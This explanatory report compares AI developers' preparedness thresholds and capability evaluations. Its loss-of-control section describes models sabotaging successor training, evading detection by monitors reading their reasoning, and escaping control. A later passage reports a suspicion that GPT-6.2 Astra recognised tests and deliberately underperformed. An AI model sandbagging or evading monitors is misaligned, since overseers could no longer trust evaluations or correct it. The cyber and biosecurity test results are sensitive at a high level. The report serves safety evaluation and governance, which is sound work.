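The companies' thresholds differ most in how much AI progress would have to speed up. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. In its example, if a normal year of progress is worth a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double the rate is worth an 81-fold increase, because the gains multiply. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time. A full year at that pace would be worth five normal years, or an increase of about 59,000-fold (9⁵) using Anthropic's example figures. OpenAI requires the pace to last only several months, but on speed alone a developer would pass Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's.

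Anthropic counts the doubling only if automation plausibly explains much of it. Since July 2026 it has also made clear that overall progress has to speed up. If AI tools made research much faster but a chip shortage slowed it by the same amount, the doubling condition would not be met. Anthropic's reason is that a steady trend would probably continue, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But under this rule a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research and not cross the threshold until its models could replace the whole research staff.

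The thresholds also differ on cost. A model that could do all the research at four times the price of the human staff would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's automation level, which requires roughly equal costs.

In March 2025, Anthropic set a separate, lower threshold as an earlier warning, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. The current policy has only the higher threshold, which Anthropic acknowledges "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company says it may be sensible to add thresholds that models would reach earlier or that are easier to measure.

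Some of these thresholds are crossed only after the effect they measure has occurred. A model reaches Google's acceleration level once its use has sped up AI progress, and OpenAI calls its own speed measure a "lagging indicator". A developer can test a model for weapons capabilities before anyone misuses it, but faster AI progress is itself the danger, and it may be well under way before the developer confirms it. Anthropic's wording is better on this point because it lets the company act on a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet seen.

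### Loss of control

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A model that might stay below the threshold if it only answered questions could cross it if Anthropic relied on it to help train its successors and judge their safety, since sabotage in that work could go unnoticed and affect every later model. The model would need only a "moderate" capacity for subterfuge, and the sabotage would only have to be plausible.

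A model reaches Google's stealth and situational awareness level if Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control, which is a low standard of proof.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tracked threshold for loss of control, but its Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers, most of them exploratory. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow scenarios, with heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model works about as well as an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people or software reading its reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is escaping control. A model that can evade detection this well would also be hard to place in the right tier, unless it demonstrated the ability when testers asked it to.

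### One model against three cyber thresholds

A hypothetical model, working alone with ordinary hacking tools, can break into the network of a company with decent security and steal its data. It can also find unknown flaws in some popular business software and turn them into working attacks. It makes no progress against the control systems of a power grid unless an expert guides it.

Under OpenAI's framework, this model reaches the High threshold. Either of its two main abilities would be enough to qualify, as long as it removed a real bottleneck for attackers. The model doesn't reach Critical because it can't compromise many well-defended systems on its own.

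Whether a model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold depends on facts outside the model. If criminal gangs that could never have run such attacks started using the model against thousands of companies, it would probably reach the threshold. If most of its users already had the skills, or defenders used similar tools to fix the flaws first, it might not. Google cites automated defence as a reason not to recommend higher security for models at this level. Its threshold is closer to the damage people care about, but testing the model alone cannot show whether the model has reached it.

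The model crosses no cyber threshold at Anthropic because the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't have one. Anthropic might still apply safeguards before releasing it. The company says it addresses other concerns through its usage policy and other work, and legal requirements through separate documents. Hacking skill could also matter under the misalignment threshold if the model were used inside the company with access to sensitive systems.

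Now suppose an improved version can break into the power grid and many other well-defended critical systems without guidance. OpenAI would move it up to Critical. Google has only one cyber level, so the improved model would cross the same threshold that the weaker one may already have crossed. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

The improved model is close to OpenAI's description of Astra. OpenAI wrote in its September announcement that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find and exploit unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated that description when the company released the model two days later. The description omits the phrase "of all severity levels", one of the more demanding parts of the threshold, so it doesn't show how OpenAI interpreted that part.

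### Should OpenAI have stopped tracking persuasion?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion as a separate category. A model would reach the Critical threshold if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" and said persuasion did not fit its criteria.

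OpenAI argues in its Frontier Governance Framework that monitoring after release is often the better defence against influence operations. That is reasonable for ordinary political propaganda. An influence campaign usually works over weeks or months, during which other people can expose or answer it. It is also hard to predict from pre-release tests how many votes a model would change.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the argument for removing persuasion as a category "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion, but he doesn't think it could cope with a model at the old Critical threshold, even with advance warning. He also doubts that it could cope with one at the old High threshold, which he describes as roughly the skill to change the direction of a country. In the LessWrong copy of the post, he adds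 that the whole point of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but the recommendation was sensible.

A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would fit OpenAI's criteria fairly well. The ability would be new and could do severe harm, which might be impossible to reverse if the people the model persuaded controlled weapons or its own safeguards. Monitoring after release would not help if the model first used this ability on OpenAI's staff. Measurement is the weak point. Google's threshold for manipulation shows that a company can write one, but Google calls the threshold exploratory and the research "nascent".

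OpenAI had a good reason to stop treating persuasion as something it could measure reliably. Its decision not to move persuasion to the Research Categories is much harder to understand, because it created those categories in the same revision for risks that need more study. Since May 2026, OpenAI has listed harmful manipulation as a risk in its Frontier Governance Framework, but it has not defined tiers for that risk, so it still has not committed to act at any level of persuasive ability.

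### Are the thresholds too vague or too high?

Many of the thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful", "substantially" and "reasonably hardened". Two honest testers could watch a model break into a practice network and disagree about whether the network was reasonably hardened. The company makes the final judgment, and it usually wants to release the model.

The developers mostly accept that the wording is loose. Google says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It gave up its list of fixed tests in 2024 partly because such tests could miss new risks or be triggered well before the real danger. It also concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge.

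A vague threshold can still work if the company treats doubt as a reason to act. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, more than three weeks before it confirmed the finding on 1 September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also describes treating a model as having reached a threshold when the company can't show that it hasn't. This makes vague wording less of a problem, but the company still decides how much doubt is enough.

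The complaint that the thresholds are too high is stronger for some capabilities than for others. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum reviewer welcomed the clearer structure of OpenAI's 2025 version but was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyberattack. In OpenAI's table, a model must reach High for cyber before safeguards against its own misbehaviour are required. Reaching High for AI research requires stronger security but not those safeguards. So if the cyber threshold is too high, OpenAI could use a model that is very capable at AI research throughout the company without them.

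Astra shows that even OpenAI's highest cyber threshold was within reach. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons has also led to real safeguards, which the company promises to "maintain or improve." The complaint is strongest for AI research, where Anthropic has dropped its earlier warning level and Google's lower threshold requires that progress has already sped up. Of the three companies' thresholds, OpenAI's High is the most useful because a model can reach it while people are still doing much of the research.

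Google's Tracked Capability Levels are one way to address thresholds that are too high, but the company has so far set them only for CBRN weapons and for stealth and situational awareness. Common thresholds would make it easier to tell whether one company was more lenient than another. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, offers a "starting point for shared AI safety standards". For cyberattacks, shared standards would require Anthropic to add a threshold to its policy and Google to say how much harm is severe enough to count.

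## How do developers test for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities?

Developers test for these capabilities in stages. The first tests are written questions that a computer can mark in minutes, and the last are trials of people attempting real laboratory work with a model's help. The early tests are quick enough to run on every new model. The later ones are much more like the harmful activity that preparedness frameworks are meant to prevent, but a single trial can take months, and the developer has often released a better model before the results are out.

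### Four kinds of test

- In a question set, the model answers exam questions that specialists have written, and the developer compares its score with theirs.
- In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from the model. They can follow up a promising answer, which a fixed exam can't do, but two experts may judge the same conversation differently.
- In an agent task, the model gets a goal and a set of tools, and works through many steps alone. The goal might be to break into a practice network.
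- In an uplift trial, researchers split people at random into a group with the model and a group without it, and compare how well they do.

Agent tasks are mostly enough for cyber testing, because a model attacks a network with the same commands a person would type. Making a biological weapon requires someone to work with living material in a laboratory, so uplift trials matter much more in biology.

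Testers also have to decide which version of a model to test. A model that refuses a question scores nothing, even if it could have answered correctly. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards released with the model, OpenAI runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't have the usual training to refuse. For others, it uses the normal model and adjusts the score for refusals.

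### Why passing a test proves less than failing it

Almost all biology tests use a proxy, a safer task that needs some of the same skills as building a weapon, because testers won't let a model help build a real one. OpenAI's working assumption is that a novice would struggle most with laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and rarely write down. Its tests for the High threshold therefore concentrate on those skills.

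A model that can't work out why a harmless experiment failed is unlikely to be able to fix a dangerous one. If a model fails a troubleshooting test, the developer can therefore rule out the danger for now, provided that troubleshooting is what holds novices back and the testers got the best out of the model. A model that passes has only one of the things a novice would need. The novice would still have to get hold of materials, do the work by hand and notice when something has gone wrong.

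An easy test is useful mainly while models fail it. Once they pass, the developer can look for a harder test or act as if the danger were real. Anthropic took the second course in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI made a similar choice in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated 17 July 2025, which treated a new agent as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI applied the same reasoning in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

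### Written tests in biology and chemistry

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements about it. The model must pick every true statement and no false ones. Guessing each statement at random would get a four-statement question right one time in sixteen and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand.

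SecureBio gave the test to 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. Astra scored far higher, with 55.8% on the set of 322 questions that OpenAI used. The images don't seem to be why people find the test hard, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 questions without images. The test doesn't measure whether the model can teach a beginner.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has written its own question sets, on which people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI found that the best models had since far surpassed the experts in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because the potential harm is greater, and it uses the biological tests to judge the whole biological and chemical category.

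OpenAI ran four tests to decide whether Astra had reached High. For three of them, it set the threshold at about the 80th-percentile expert's score. For the fourth, which tested tacit knowledge, it used the score experts would get by giving their most common answer to each question.

| Test | Questions | Bar | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
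| ProtocolQA: errors in well-known published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The tacit knowledge result depends on how one counts refusals. The two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so Astra apparently refused or avoided about 16 questions. OpenAI counts these as correct to get an upper bound. Leaving them out would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the bar, so OpenAI's conclusion holds under either method unless Astra would have got the refused questions wrong.

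ProtocolQA was the only one of the four tests that Astra failed, even though it uses common procedures with glaring errors. Astra did better on TroubleshootingBench, where the procedures are private and the errors subtler. OpenAI did not treat this one failure as a reason to rule out High capability. That was sensible given the three passes, but it also means these tests are no longer much use for ruling it out. OpenAI is considering retiring two of them because they may be too easy for current models.

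The tests for Critical are harder, because that threshold covers help to experts who want to make something new. OpenAI used four, all of which require the model to predict the results of biological experiments. Three rely on unpublished data, so the model is much less likely to have seen the answers. Astra missed the bar on all four. It came closest in predicting how well variants of a viral shell would package, scoring 0.528 against a bar of 0.600, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A simple baseline from a freely available protein model scores 0.288. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship from July 2026, had scored 0.529, so Astra did not improve on it.

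These failures are good evidence that Astra was below Critical if OpenAI set the tests' thresholds correctly. OpenAI admits that this was difficult for the three new tests. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one of the tests it also used a statistical baseline.

SecureBio tested Astra separately, with mixed results. The model set a new record of 57.8% on the virology test, but it matched Sol on a test about human pathogens and did slightly worse on another. It improved more as an agent. When asked to rebuild specialised biological AI models from published papers, a helpful-only version reached 83% of the original performance, compared with 69% for Sol. AISI published its own study of this ability in October 2026, because restricting access to a biological tool protects less if an agent can rebuild it from the paper. SecureBio also saw the first answer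 to get full marks on a test about evading biosecurity screening, though its reviewers were unsure whether the approach would work in practice.

### Trials with people

In an uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the internet group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Based partly on this result, Anthropic said it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3, the next level of safeguards in its policy. However, the trial tested only written plans, and participants didn't have to make anything work in practice.

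For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory experiment with 153 people who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. The participants came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

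Each participant worked alone, without a protocol or a teacher, on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from handling small volumes of liquid to growing cells and producing a harmless research virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of the funders. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

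Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main endpoint, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without AI (6.6%). The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

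The completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6% don't rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% chance of some benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. However, it is consistent with the finding that a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers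 tracked.

Anthropic's figure of 2.5 lies just inside this interval, so the two trials contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. However, they measured different things, and the interval is very wide.

### Why do exams and the laboratory point different ways?

Hong and colleagues think one reason is who asks the questions. Experts wrote the Virology Capabilities Test in technical language, and they can often tell when a model's answer is wrong, which novices can't do. In the DNA assembly task, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to order the right things.

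Much of the work is also hard to describe in text. People had to keep their samples sterile and judge by eye whether cells were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

A third possibility is that the participants didn't use the models well. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. Heavier users did no better in the cell task, which suggests that this wasn't the main problem, but how skillfully participants asked questions may matter more than how many they asked.

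A beginner probably gets less help from a model than the exam scores suggest, but a determined person could probably now get more than the trial found. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case because models, tools and people's familiarity with them have all improved. In some ways, however, the trial was easier than a real attempt, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

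### What the 2026 system cards conclude

OpenAI has treated models as High in biology and chemistry for sixteen months as a precaution, without settling whether a novice could really do more with them. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treated all three new models as High. In September it did the same for Astra, "precautionarily", and said that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the November card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the newest models are also High in both areas, and below Critical.

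The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret than that on its predecessor. Mowshowitz notes that its scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly on the Critical tests. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. If it did, low scores could not be used to rule out dangerous capabilities.

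OpenAI has also begun testing abilities closer to research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights three new evaluations. In one, which is based on 21 results from seven academics, the model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis. In another, it invents new computational methods, which OpenAI grades separately for accuracy and novelty. The third, by Sequitur, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself, using harmless organisms.

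The simulated laboratory is probably the most important of these for interpreting the trial by Hong and colleagues. Their novices struggled partly because the work required manual skill. A model that can run automated equipment depends much less on a novice's manual skill, and a trial of novices working at a bench does not test that possibility.

### What would a trial with 2026 models add?

Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the second half of the study. No trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to be public. Such a trial would show whether the large gains on written tests carry over to laboratory work.

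Repeating the original trial with newer models would not be enough, because so few people finished. By a standard calculation (90% power, one-sided test at the 5% level), showing that AI had doubled a completion rate of 6.6% would take roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as in the original. A new trial could use fewer people if more of them could finish the tasks, or if progress through the steps were the main endpoint from the start. The new trial should also include a group properly trained to use the models, which would help separate the models' limits from beginners' difficulty in using them.

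A clear result from such a trial, positive or negative, would be more useful than another record score on the virology exam. A positive result would give OpenAI evidence for the High designation it made as a precaution, and a negative one would give it a reason to reconsider.

### Cyber: from puzzles to simulated networks

AISI began testing cyber capabilities in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. It then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level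 tasks.

Each of these tasks tests one skill, while a real attack combines dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, called The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours.

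In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. GPT-5.5 then finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had reached 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also became the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

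The success rate for Mythos Preview doubled without a new model release. With only ten attempts each time, some of that could be luck, but the first completion of Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement. The change also shows that a developer can't rely on a test it ran a few weeks earlier if it has kept training the model.

These ranges are easier than many real targets because the model starts with a foothold inside the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. The tests may also understate the model's ability in one way. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), and performance was still improving at the cap, so an attacker with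 more money could continue past that point.

### How fast are cyber capabilities growing?

AISI, like METR, also measures time horizons. It uses its narrow cyber tasks and a success rate of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, that it was too early to know whether these results marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

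The estimate is fairly robust to the choice of models, since dropping any single model from the data before Mythos Preview keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is much less reliable for the most capable models. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could tell that its horizon was long but not how long. AISI could calculate a horizon only by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a small fraction of what it allows on the ranges, because models succeed too often without the limit.

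In July 2026, AISI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber tests, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that this does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag held, defenders would have less than a year between a worrying test result and anyone being able to run a similar model without safeguards.

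### Results since Mythos Preview

AISI doesn't appear to have published a range result for GPT-6 Astra. The best outside evidence comes from Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
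| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels predict model performance poorly. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. A developer trying to rule out a capability therefore can't assume that a model that fails at one level will also fail at the next.

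On longer attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol. The two models scored about the same at evading detection, with 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. AISI's undefended ranges don't require evasion, so a model could reliably finish The Last Ones and still get caught on a monitored network.

OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, and were not allowed to give it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke through the operating system's defences within 12 hours. These results were part of the case for placing Astra at Critical. In Irregular's tests, by contrast, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target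 and solved none of the seven elite challenges.

The two findings are compatible because the targets were different and OpenAI ran the model at its highest reasoning setting with up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's successes are stronger evidence than Irregular's failures about whether Astra can ever break a well-protected system, because one working attack proves that it can, while a failed attack may only mean that the tester stopped too soon. Irregular's failures are still useful evidence that Astra can't break every such system.

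Unlike biology tests, cyber tests can have the model do the dangerous thing itself, at least in a laboratory. A model that finds and exploits an unknown flaw in a real browser doesn't need a novice to carry out lab work. Some cyber tests are still proxies, and not always good ones. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated because the model remembered old vulnerabilities. In one case it failed to exploit the intended flaw and got in through another it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, and it found two flaws that nobody had reported.

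The first results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest a smaller improvement. According to Mowshowitz, AISI puts the model at the frontier in cyber, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. These would test the newest models better than another undefended network would.

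## How do developers tell whether a model is speeding up AI research?

Nobody can measure the speed of AI research directly, so developers estimate it from how long a task their models can finish, how much of their code the models write, what their staff report, and how fast each new model improves on the last. The resulting estimates differ widely. In the most thorough outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of AI.

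Developers' frameworks track this capability because it shortens the time left to prepare for every other risk. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months. Even a doubling of the pace could leave a developer unprepared. Suppose a developer expects a model to reach a dangerous cyber threshold in two years and needs 18 months to build the safeguards. If the pace doubles, the model reaches the threshold in one year, six months before the safeguards are ready, unless AI speeds up the work on safeguards too.

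### METR's time horizon

METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model that completes 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 15% of day-long tasks has a horizon of two hours. The model might finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

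| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from a table METR published in January 2026. A correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

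The doubling time depends on the starting date. With its revised method, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) still found a doubling every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), although it had to reuse old estimates for the models before GPT-4. The doubling time was 131 days for the period since 2023 (about 7-fold growth a year) and 89 days for the period since 2024 (about 17-fold). Most later estimates are around four months, or 8-fold growth a year. A commentary on the January figures, *METR Time Horizons*, expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

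The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

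Treating every doubling of the time horizon as equal is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may explain some of the fast growth since then, but it can't explain the growth from one hour to twelve hours.

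By spring 2026, the best models were reaching the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and its June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is disputed. On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

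### Research tasks with and without a score

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

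Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The result is still useful for comparing models, since they all had the same task. The comparison shows that Claude has become extremely good at improving something when it can measure the result of every attempt.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized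 models. The agents also had far more working time than two people have in a week, though a company could easily afford the computing power.

AI has done worse when experts judged the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but METR's November tests point the same way. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

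### How much of the code does AI write?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, according to Anthropic. The figure had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code.

The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put it at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90% by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and concluded that AI was probably not yet writing that much of the company's code.

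In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic also says human review of this code has become a bottleneck.

### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days had 40 days of coding and 60 days of everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The coding now takes 4 days and the rest still takes 60. The project is finished in 64 days, so research has sped up by

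1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.56 times.

Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days, a speed-up of only 1.67 times. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. It explains how AI could write nearly all of a company's code without producing the doubling in speed that some thresholds require.

AI can push research past this limit by speeding up the other work even slightly, so the limit is less reassuring than it looks. If coding is ten times faster and everything else is 1.3 times faster, the project takes about 50 days, which means research is twice as fast.

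The calculation also assumes that each project needs the same amount of code as before. If that were true, code output could grow only as fast as research, by at most 1.67 times in this example, but Anthropic's code output grew eightfold. Either each project now uses much more code, or much of the extra code is worth little.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, thinks most of the extra code is useful. He uses a standard economic formula in which researchers can partly replace other work with code. If code output grows by a factor M and coding used to take a share β of researchers' time, their total output grows by M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, total output grows by a factor of 2.83, or 2.3 with the 40% coding share from the example above. The result barely changes when he makes code easier or harder to substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would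 move time to other work, and only an enormous speed-up in coding could explain the eightfold growth, whereas if it is a good substitute, they would spend more time coding and a smaller speed-up would be enough.

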